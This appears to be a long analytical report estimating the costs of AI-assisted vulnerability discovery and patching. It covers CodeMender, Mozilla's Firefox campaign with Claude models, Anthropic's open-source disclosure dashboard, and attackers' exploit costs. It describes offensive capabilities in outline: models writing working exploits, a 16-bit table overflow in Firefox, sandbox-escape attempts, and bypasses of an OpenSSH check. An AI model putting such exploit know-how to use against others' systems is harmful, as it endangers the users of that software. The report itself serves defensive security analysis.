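CodeMender customers pay by the token. In November 2026 its default model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). That model's standard price is $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, with a 50% discount until the end of 2026. Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model, costs $4 and $20, which is 2.7 times the standard Flash price.

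A hypothetical repair session with 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $2.25 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $6 with Gemini 4 Argon, before discounts. The price list has separate columns for the model and CodeMender, with identical prices, and it is unclear from the list whether customers pay both. If they do, the fees would double but still be far below the roughly $73 that each review cost in the competition test, unless real sessions use many times more tokens.

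Customers can replace these invented token counts with their own. As Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* explains, the program displays a running token count and prints a total at the end of a session. Three details affect what the total means:

- The final summary appears only when a command finishes successfully. Adding up the summaries would therefore leave out failed sessions and understate the campaign cost. The project's billing report includes them.
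- The displayed input and output can leave out the model's internal reasoning, which Google charges as output on its Gemini models. Input that the system has stored from an earlier request costs a tenth of the normal price with Gemini 3.8 Flash and a twentieth with Gemini 4 Argon. Google Cloud has added a command that lists these kinds of token separately.
- Builds, tests and exploits run on the customer's own machines, so the token price doesn't cover them.

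Google added time limits for CodeMender's commands in November 2026. When a search reaches its limit, the program stops and reports what it has found. This should help customers avoid long, unproductive searches like those in FuzzingBrain's benchmark.

A customer could calculate the cost per approved patch by recording the fees, machine time and reviewing hours for every session, and the number of patches developers approved. Google could publish the same figures for its own open-source fixes.

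### Making a whole class of flaws harmless

Besides patching individual flaws, CodeMender can rewrite code so that many flaws of the same kind become harmless, including ones that nobody has found. Popa and Flynn's example is libwebp, Google's widely used image library. In 2023, attackers used a buffer overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, as part of an attack on iPhones that required no action from the victim.

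Like many C programs, libwebp often refers to a buffer by its starting address, and nothing in the compiled program prevents it from reading or writing past the end. CodeMender annotated parts of the library to tell the compiler how long each buffer is. The compiler then inserts a check before the program uses the buffer. The check stops the program if it tries to go past the end, so an attacker may still cause a crash but can't use the overflow to run code. When an annotation caused a compilation error or a failed test, the agent corrected its change.

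Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made CVE-2023-4863 unexploitable, along with most other buffer overflows in the parts of libwebp where CodeMender applied them. This changes the denominator of the cost fraction. The cost of a normal patch is the cost of one repaired flaw, but the cost of the annotations covers every flaw they make harmless:

*cost per flaw made harmless = cost of hardening ÷ number of flaws made harmless.*

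Suppose annotating a library and reviewing the changes costs $10,000, and finding and fixing one flaw costs $2,000, as in the invented project at the start. Hardening is cheaper if the library contains more than five exploitable overflows that somebody would otherwise have to find and fix. With 20 such flaws, hardening costs $500 per flaw, and with two, $5,000. Part of the saving comes from not having to search for flaws, since the checks work even on those nobody has located.

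Future savings are hard to estimate because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a library contains. CVE-2023-4863 doesn't count as a future saving, because libwebp's developers had fixed it before CodeMender added the annotations. One could make a better estimate by adding the same annotations to an old version of the library and rerunning the proofs of concept for all its known overflows. The share that the checks stopped would show how well hardening works, and the rate at which people had found such flaws would suggest how many remain. Popa and Flynn give no such count to support their use of "most".

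Hardening also has drawbacks that a small patch usually avoids. Reviewers have to check edits throughout the code, developers have to keep the annotations correct as the code changes, and the extra checks can slow the program down. The protection works only in copies compiled with the checks turned on, and users still have to install the new version.

The distinction also matters for CodeMender's 72 fixes, because Popa and Flynn don't say whether the total includes hardening changes. If it does, one set of annotations that protects against dozens of overflows might count as one fix, or several small annotation changes might count as several fixes without removing any exploitable flaw. Even if Google published its total spending, dividing it by 72 would give the cost per accepted change, which could be well above or below the cost per flaw made harmless.

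## Vendors repairing their own code: Firefox and Claude Security

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview found most of them, including 271 fixed in the Firefox 150 release. Mozilla's description of the work doesn't include its cost or the hours spent. Judging by the number of people involved, each fix probably cost very roughly $950 to $3,800 in staff time.

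### Twenty-two flaws in two weeks

Anthropic first asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find previously published flaws in old versions of Firefox, and it found a high percentage of them. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so Anthropic moved on to the current version, starting with the JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released, which an attacker may have overwritten.

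One Anthropic researcher reproduced the bug on a separate virtual machine, and two others confirmed it. They then filed a report with a patch Claude had written. By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla suggested that Anthropic send everything in bulk, including crashes that might be unrelated to security. This moved the triage to engineers who knew the code and could probably do it faster.

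Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 of the bugs as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts the other 90 as ordinary bugs, most of which Mozilla has fixed. Engineers therefore had to review about five reports for every vulnerability. If each report took one hour at $100 an hour, review would cost about $510 per vulnerability. That figure overstates the cost because it assigns all the review time to vulnerabilities, although the ordinary bugs were worth fixing too.

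Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes to the code within hours, and they had fixed all 22 vulnerabilities by the release of Firefox 148, a few weeks after Anthropic first contacted Mozilla. Vendors in Project Zero's 2021 figures took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability. Mozilla says it could verify the bugs quickly because the reports included minimal test cases, the shortest inputs that still trigger a bug.

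The reports also included candidate patches, which the Firefox team found useful, but neither organisation says how many Mozilla used unchanged. Anthropic advises maintainers to review patches that pass its automatic checks as they would any other outsider's patch.

The only dollar figure Anthropic gives is about $4,000 in model fees for a separate test of whether Claude could write exploits for the flaws. Claude wrote two, at about $2,000 each. Anthropic says finding a flaw was an order of magnitude cheaper than exploiting one. If Anthropic is comparing costs per success, finding each vulnerability cost about $200 in model fees, or about $4,400 for all 22.

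### Mozilla's own search system

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the search system that Mozilla built on top of its fuzzing infrastructure after fixing Anthropic's first reports. The system starts many temporary virtual machines and gives the model on each one a file to examine. Mozilla essentially tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model writes an input and runs it to check whether the suspected bug is real.

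Running the code made the method practical. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code and produced too many false reports to be used at scale. The new system discards suspected bugs it can't reproduce. Mozilla doesn't give a false-report rate for the new system, so it's unknown how much triage remains.

One of the published bugs that the system found had gone undetected by fuzzers for years. Firefox stored a measurement for web tables in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535. The model got around Firefox's limit by using a special setting that makes a cell span all remaining rows, then overflowed the field by adding more than 65,535 rows.

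Besides finding bugs, Mozilla had to remove duplicates of known ones, assess the rest and track each one until a fix shipped. Getting this system to work took many rounds of adjustment with the engineers who received the reports, and much of it would not transfer to another company's code. But Mozilla could switch to a new model with little effort. It had already built the system with Claude Opus 4.6 when it got access to Mythos Preview, so a good part of the development cost came before the 271 findings.

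Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, reports that the 271 flaws are more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 found for Firefox 148. The better model may not account for all of that increase. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.6 search from outside Mozilla, while Mozilla ran the Mythos Preview search with its own system and engineers. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques. To separate their effects, it would have to run both models through the same system on the same files.

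The April total also includes bugs from other sources:

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

The three approximate figures come from Mozilla's statement that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. Language models in Mozilla's system therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or 82%.

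### Severity and the number of fixes

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. A moderate flaw also requires the victim to do something unusual, and a low one is a nuisance, such as a harmless crash.

Mozilla bases the high rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't try to build an exploit. It assumes that an attacker could exploit any serious memory error with enough effort. This avoids expensive analysis and makes engineers less likely to dismiss a dangerous flaw, but some of the 180 may not be exploitable in practice.

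An attacker normally has to combine several exploitable flaws to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer. The cost per prevented attack could therefore be much higher than the cost per fix. Some of the bugs Mozilla published let an attacker escape the sandbox. To look for these, the model could modify the code that runs inside the sandbox, which simulates an attacker who has already used another flaw to take control of that code.

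A cost per CVE number would be even less informative. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs, including the 271, under three CVE numbers. If fixing them had cost a hypothetical $1 million, that would be about $333,000 per CVE number but about $3,200 per bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since started publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. With one CVE number per bug, the cost per CVE number for the same work would be about a hundredth as much. Braun and Kerschbaumer also warn against judging security by CVE counts, because vendors don't have to assign numbers to flaws they discover themselves.

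### The staff behind the fixes

More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort. Others built the search system, sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla's account doesn't show how many of the patches a model drafted. The *Firefox AI Coding Policy* lets contributors use AI but holds AI-assisted patches to the same standards as any others, and makes the person who submits a patch responsible for it. Braun and Kerschbaumer write that Mozilla now uses language models to fix security bugs as well as to find them.

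The headcount allows a rough estimate of the labour:

*staff cost per fix = people × hours per person × hourly wage ÷ fixes.*

Mozilla doesn't give the hours, so the table tries three assumptions, with 100 people at $100 an hour:

| Assumed time per person | Fixes | Hours per fix | Staff cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 423 | 9 | $950 |
| All of April | 423 | 38 | $3,800 |
| February to April, full-time | About 550 | 87 | $8,700 |

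The first two assumptions fit Semiconductor Engineering's range of 6 to 40 hours per vulnerability. The third is probably too high, because it implies that a hundred engineers did nothing else for three months and took twice as long per fix as the top of that range. The estimates leave out everyone who worked on the effort without contributing code. They also assume the hundred people wrote all the fixes, including those for bugs that outsiders reported.

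Staff time probably cost more than the search. Anthropic's OpenBSD campaign cost hundreds of dollars in model fees per finding. At $500 each, the 271 Firefox findings would have cost about $136,000 in model fees, while staff time at $950 per fix would come to about $257,000. Mozilla hasn't said what it paid for the model, if anything.

Stiennon's *More Mythos and Mozilla* quotes Stephanie Domas, Mozilla's vice president of security, who compares the 423 fixes in April with 31 in a release a year earlier and attributes both to the "same team". If Mozilla didn't hire anyone, the additional fixes may have added little to its payroll. But they took time the engineers could have spent on other work. Mozilla describes long days over several months, and says in *The zero-days are numbered* that other companies may have to "reprioritize everything else". A company that can't postpone its other projects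 would have to pay for more staff.

### Why owners fix faster

By 22 May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. That count isn't comparable to Mozilla's 271 out of 271, because Mozilla counted only flaws it had already fixed and didn't report how many were still waiting. Many of the open-source reports were also recent. Still, there are good reasons to expect a vendor repairing its own code to be faster.

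A vendor that finds flaws in its own code can skip most of the disclosure process. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it or a security firm usually reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. The maintainer then has to understand the report and repeat some of the checks. Mozilla could check each flaw in Firefox once, and could also compare new findings with its restricted bug reports, which outsiders can't see.

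Paid staff also matter, because Mozilla could move its engineers onto security work when the findings arrived, whereas volunteers have to find the time. The advantage doesn't come from keeping the code secret, since Firefox is itself open source. Several open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they need longer to write patches.

The owner usually also has the best tests. Anthropic expects maintainers to know best how to build automatic checks for their own code. The controlled repair tests suggested that thorough test suites should reduce the cost of review, but Mozilla gives no rejection rate that would confirm this for Firefox.

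Mozilla controls its own releases, which shortens the last stage. It shipped further fixes in small updates before and after Firefox 150, and it adopted a faster release cycle in September 2026. It also keeps the details of fixed bugs private until most users have updated, which gives attackers less time to use them as N-days. The developer of a library such as SQLite has less control, because other companies have to update their products too.

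An owner can also redesign the software to stop a whole class of attacks. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing each escape separately. It later saw in its logs that Mythos Preview had tried this kind of attack many times and failed. This is better evidence for hardening than Google's estimate for libwebp, because a capable model tested the defence, but Mozilla doesn't say what the change cost.

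### Claude Security's first 2,100 patches

Claude Security is an Anthropic product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks since the public beta opened to them. That is about 100 a day. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code.

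Anthropic doesn't define "patched". The word most naturally means that customers applied the changes to their code, though they may not have reviewed or deployed every change. If the figure instead counts patches that only passed automatic tests, the error rates of 20% to 40% in the OSS-CRS team's review would leave 1,260 to 1,680 correct patches.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many customers the count covers, how severe the flaws were or how many proposed fixes customers rejected. The total could be about the same whether a thousand companies fixed two minor bugs each or ten companies fixed 210 serious ones each. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in a high figure, and outsiders can't inspect fixes in private code. Mozilla's results are easier to check because Firefox's code is public and Mozilla has released a sample of the bug reports. Anthropic gives no fees or staff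 hours for the 2,100 patches, so readers can't calculate a cost per fix.

Other companies with access to Mythos Preview have mostly reported findings. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Its team considers the false-positive rate better than human testers'. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. This suggests that Mozilla isn't the only vendor that can quickly produce more fixes, at least for a time.

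### OpenAI's models and the remaining bugs in Firefox

OpenAI's comparable product is Codex Security, originally called Aardvark. OpenAI has also searched Firefox with a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, and says it found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities and gave Mozilla suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mozilla has begun shipping updates. The 81 findings are all from one browser and don't show how many flaws Codex Security's customers have fixed.

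TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with finding 167 flaws fixed in one October release. That may be the total number of security fixes in the release, only some of them due to OpenAI, so OpenAI's own figure of 81 is safer to use for GPT-6 Cyber.

In April, Mozilla argued that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders could now find them all. TechSpot reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said automated techniques now cover, as far as Mozilla can tell, the full range of bugs that cause vulnerabilities. If so, the April effort was partly a one-time expense, and the number of fixes should fall as Mozilla works through the old bugs. But Mozilla wrote in May that it hadn't reached the end of them, and another company's model found 81 more within about six months. Some of these may be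 in code that Mozilla wrote after April. If most are old, a vendor should expect to pay for another round of repairs when a better model arrives, even if each fix costs no more than before.

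## Anthropic's open-source scans: from finding to released fix

Mozilla could repair Firefox itself, but when Anthropic's models find a flaw in other open-source software, outside firms and maintainers have to confirm it, fix it and release the fix. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to open-source projects, and the projects fixed about three a day. Anthropic's public record of this work doesn't include costs or hours. Based on assumed hours at $100 each, human labour had cost roughly $1,900 to $14,400 per fix by November, about 70% of it for checking findings rather than repairing code.

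### Project Glasswing and its dashboard

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the members and values the programme's model credits at $100 million. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic extended it to about 150 more in June. Within a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software.

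Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and had covered more than 1,000 of them by May. It publishes the results on a dashboard. The latest figures from Anthropic (2026) are for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
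| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces, before anyone has checked it. Candidates accumulate much faster than people can review them. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November, the totals had grown by almost 9,000 candidates but only about 400 reviews.

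The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but not all of those need a fix. The figure includes previously reported flaws and "won't fix" findings, which are bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code.

The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers through this route. Some of these are probably duplicates, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report everything its partners confirm. It considers how many reports a project already has before sending more. Sending the other 4,147 would take 16 months at the average pace since May of 8.5 reviewed reports a day.

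### Reports and fixes since May

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the 22 May totals to a security mailing list the day after Anthropic published them. The two sets of figures are 164 days apart:

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 |
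| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 12.8 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21.3 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18.0 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws in November and maintainers had kept fixing 3.2 a day, they would have needed nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458. Many of those will never need a fix, so the real backlog is smaller.

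The pace of fixing seems to have changed little. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 fixes on the dashboard in early September. That implies about 3.0 fixes a day before then and 3.8 a day afterwards, though the exact rates depend on when Anthropic collected the September figure.

The figure of 21 reports a day excludes duplicates, so maintainers probably received more. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total number of reports fell between October and November because Anthropic found that many duplicated its own findings and stopped counting them. Garrity's company VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted two duplicates in Anthropic's records in September and 1,670 in November. If maintainers had received all of these, and spent time on each, they would have been handling about 31 reports a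 day from Anthropic.

### Three counts of the fixes

Anthropic describes the 629 as flaws for which maintainers have created and released fixes, but its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed" after the report. A landed patch is in the project's code but may not be in a release yet, so the number of released fixes could be somewhat below 629. In mid-June, for example, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. In October it shipped 22 security fixes together, a few weeks earlier than planned because one of the flaws was significant (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

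The true figure could also be higher, because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to find the patch itself, and uses Claude to search for such patches. The count may also include flaws that maintainers fixed because somebody else reported them. Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic told them. Delays in reporting make such overlaps more likely and waste the money spent on review.

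Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings, which lists far fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats the figure. The number may be lower because Anthropic marks a flaw as fixed in the ledger only once it is ready to publish the details, normally about 45 days after a patch. Garrity suspects that Anthropic doesn't check the ledger carefully enough.

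The 217 is probably too low. Garrity has traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's discoveries, using public advisories and changes to the Linux kernel as well as the ledger. His list isn't limited to the flaws on the dashboard, so it doesn't confirm the 629 either. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. Most of the others may not have been useful to them, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

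### Schneier's doubts and Anthropic's reasons

The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the data early on. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he accepts that the model finds many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but finds it strange that almost none had a patch. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he writes. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it.

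Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint about secrecy. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short code calculated from the full report. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether the text has changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding by the time it published the hash, though not necessarily by any earlier date in its own records. It doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or that the maintainers agreed with the report. The ledger also doesn't match the dashboard, which gives outsiders a good reason to keep asking for details.

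One reason Anthropic gave in May for the low number of fixes was that most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. That was reasonable at the time but explains less now, because by 2 November all 1,596 reports from before 22 May were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 fixes had been for these reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them.

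Anthropic also said that it was missing some fixes. But flaws without a known fix outnumber those with one by seven to one, so it would have had to miss a great many for this to explain the gap.

The best explanation for the figures is that maintainers were already overloaded. The number of waiting reports tripled while the rate of fixing stayed nearly constant, as one would expect if maintainers' time was the limit. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked for slower reporting for that reason.

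Maintainers also seem to have prioritized the more serious flaws. By 22 May, they had fixed 14% of the high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported (75 of 530) but only 2% of the less serious ones (22 of 1,066). A low overall fix rate is less worrying if most of the unfixed flaws are minor, but 455 high- or critical-severity flaws remained unfixed on that date. The November totals don't separate the fixes by severity.

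The severity ratings are uncertain. Outside firms have given the same rating as Claude to 88% of the findings they have rated in the ledger. In September, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that high. Anthropic says projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see when it assigns a rating.

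### The work of checking

Anthropic has hired six security firms to check findings and write the reports. The maintainer then has to decide whether the project considers the behaviour a vulnerability, and write and test a fix. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is probably elapsed time rather than working time. The average also covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it will rise as they patch older ones that are still open.

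In October, Anthropic began offering OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings straight to maintainers who sign up, without outside review. This avoids the wait for the reviewing firms but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Unlike reviewed reports, these findings don't automatically start a 90-day countdown to publication. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

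In an early test of the scanner, penetration testers, who are paid to look for ways into systems, assessed 97 findings rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found them especially useful when they included a working exploit, because an engineer could verify the flaw at once.

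curl's experience was less favourable. On 5 November, the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes filing them as separate issues over several days to soften the impact on his team. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs, and one as completely wrong. They therefore had to assess nine reports for every vulnerability, and Stenberg found the reports far too long.

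These results are compatible because the penetration testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, while the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings low and the other medium. curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Of the 45 reports, 41 described real problems, so the scanner was mostly right about the code but wrong about the problems' importance to security. Stenberg is considering leaving the service if it keeps sending such trivial findings.

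Other tools have created similar work for the curl team. In 2025, the team reviewed 809 possible problems reported by the companies ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% were real, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. In June 2026, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining the code, apparently with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. The team had confirmed one as a vulnerability within a week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

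### Human cost per released fix

A rough estimate has to cover the firms' review, the maintainers' assessment of reports, and the repair. By 2 November, there had been 10.1 outside reviews and 5.8 acknowledged reports for each fix. The hours in the table are assumptions. The range for review follows the CNCF's estimate that evaluating a report takes hours to days, but is capped at one working day. The range for repair is Semiconductor Engineering's 6 to 40 hours. Each hour is priced at $100.

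| Work | Assumed hours each | Number per fix | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by an outside firm | 1 to 8 | 10.1 | $1,000 to $8,100 |
| Assessment by a maintainer | 0.5 to 4 | 5.8 | $300 to $2,300 |
| Writing, testing and releasing the fix | 6 to 40 | 1 | $600 to $4,000 |
| Total | | | $1,900 to $14,400 |

The low figure for review is plausible. If the Trail of Bits engineer worked 40 hours on curl, the 22 issues took an average of about 1.8 hours each, including the search. The high figure would be reasonable for a hard-to-reproduce flaw in unfamiliar code.

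The estimate divides the cost of all the checking so far among the 629 flaws that already have a fix, although some of that checking will lead to fixes later. If maintainers eventually fixed every flaw that the firms confirmed, there would be about one review and one assessment per fix, and each fix would cost roughly $760 to $5,300. The cost per fix therefore depends about as much on how many of the waiting flaws get fixed as on how long each review takes.

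The number of fixes is also uncertain. Using the ledger's 217 fixes instead of the dashboard's 629 would make the range $4,400 to $34,200. None of these figures includes the model fees for the scans. There were 60 candidates for every fix, so even $10 per candidate would add $600 per fix.

The estimates also leave out the cost of installing the fixes. They count volunteers' time as if somebody paid for it, which is a reasonable way to measure the work a fix takes but not actual spending.

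### Funding for the people who fix flaws

Anthropic has offered much more in model credits than in money. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but not for a maintainer to review it. By August 2026, Anthropic had donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The same announcement introduced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software, automate that work or protect projects against whole classes of attack.

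At $100 an hour, the $4 million in donations would buy 40,000 hours, or about eight hours for each of the 5,087 reports. That would have covered the work maintainers had done by November, valued at an estimated $0.6 million to $4 million. Fixing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would cost another $2.7 million to $18 million. But the donations went to organisations that also do other work, so only part of the money can have reached the people handling these reports.

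Some of the other support comes as labour. Anthropic works with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers process and sort reports. OpenAI and Trail of Bits jointly lend engineers to open-source projects, as they did with curl. DARPA's bonuses go to the teams that built the competition systems, while huntr is one of the few schemes that pay maintainers for fixes.

More money would help only if it bought time from people who know the code. A security firm can confirm that a flaw is real without understanding the whole project, but the maintainer has to decide whether a patch will break something else. A volunteer with another job may not have time to work more hours, even if paid. A project could use a grant to hire a new maintainer, but an experienced one would have to train them first.

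### Reports with patches attached

OSS Scanner includes a suggested fix with some of its reports, and many of the 45 that curl received had one. Stenberg writes that a few of the patches were almost exactly right. More often, somebody had to work through the report and write the fix. Later in November, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. This is a much higher share than the 12% on the dashboard, but curl has an unusually active team that had asked for the reports, so the suggested patches may explain little of the difference.

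A patch can also be dangerous if the report is wrong. In one of the 45 cases, the model reported a vulnerability in curl code that was correct, and its proposed patch would have introduced that vulnerability.

Fixing OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, also took more than one attempt. Claude found that people who hadn't logged in could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code, even if an administrator had disabled that feature. Anthropic sent patches, and version 10.5 moved the security check earlier. Claude then found two ways around the new check, and Anthropic worked with the maintainers on further changes for version 10.6, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). The work removed about a fifth of the OpenSSH code that a stranger could reach in a default build,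 but it took two releases and more of the maintainers' time than a single patch would have.

There is no good evidence yet that attaching patches has raised the overall fix rate. The dashboard doesn't separate reports with patches from those without, and its latest figures date from less than four weeks after OSS Scanner's launch. The slight increase in fixes per day since September could have many other causes. Anthropic could test the effect by attaching patches to a random half of its less serious reports and comparing the share of each group that maintainers fix within 90 days.

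If patches do help, most of the saving would probably come from getting more flaws fixed. Writing, testing and releasing the fix makes up less than a third of the estimated cost, so even a patch that needed no further work would save no more than that. If patches instead let maintainers fix twice as many of the already-checked flaws, with each repair taking as long as before, the same checking would produce 1,258 fixes instead of 629. The cost per fix would then fall by about 35%, to between roughly $1,200 and $9,200.

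## What discovery and exploitation cost an attacker

An attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into a working exploit. In a May 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview exploited known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine for about $1,400 each in model fees, including failed runs. An exploit for a flaw that nobody has reported yet costs more, very roughly $2,700 to $23,000, because the attacker also pays for the search. Published prices of only a few cents or dollars are for easier targets. Almost all the figures come from defenders' tests, which leave out many of a real attacker's expenses.

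The full price includes failures at both stages:

*cost per exploit = (cost of the search + cost of all exploitation attempts) ÷ working exploits.*

### Searching OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 for about a thousand runs. According to Carlini and colleagues, its search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs. The FFmpeg search found a 16-year-old flaw that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed, as well as several important ones. Carlini and colleagues think the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to exploit, so an attacker could pay for a search that finds flaws and still be unable to use any of them.

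Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of two other searches, which had very different results. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model scanned hundreds of files in several hours, found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger complete control of a file server. At the OpenBSD average of $20 a run, 300 files would cost about $6,000, including the exploit. In the Linux kernel, several thousand scans found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's other defences prevented the model from exploiting any of them. Three thousand runs at $20 would cost $60,000. The model did write Linux exploits that give full control to someone who already has an account on the machine.

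OpenBSD and FFmpeg are among the most carefully checked programs, so flaws in neglected software are probably cheaper to find. The competition teams' open tools reported flaws in other open-source projects for roughly $20 to $90 each. However, more findings don't by themselves show that searching has become cheaper. Epoch AI points out that the jump in findings with Mythos Preview could partly reflect a sharp rise in spending, and that earlier models might have found some of the same flaws.

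### The $50 run

The website Live in the Future puts the cost of discovering the serious OpenBSD flaw at under $50, which is the cost of the successful run. It compares this with the $2.5 million that Zerodium, which buys exploits, pays for a way to take over an Android phone, and concludes that costs have fallen 50,000-fold.

An attacker with $50 could afford two or three average runs. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw, the attacker's chance of success would be about one in 400. Zerodium's price is 50,000 times $50, but 125 times the campaign total of $20,000. Even the second comparison is between different things, because the OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, while Zerodium pays for complete control of a phone without any action by its owner.

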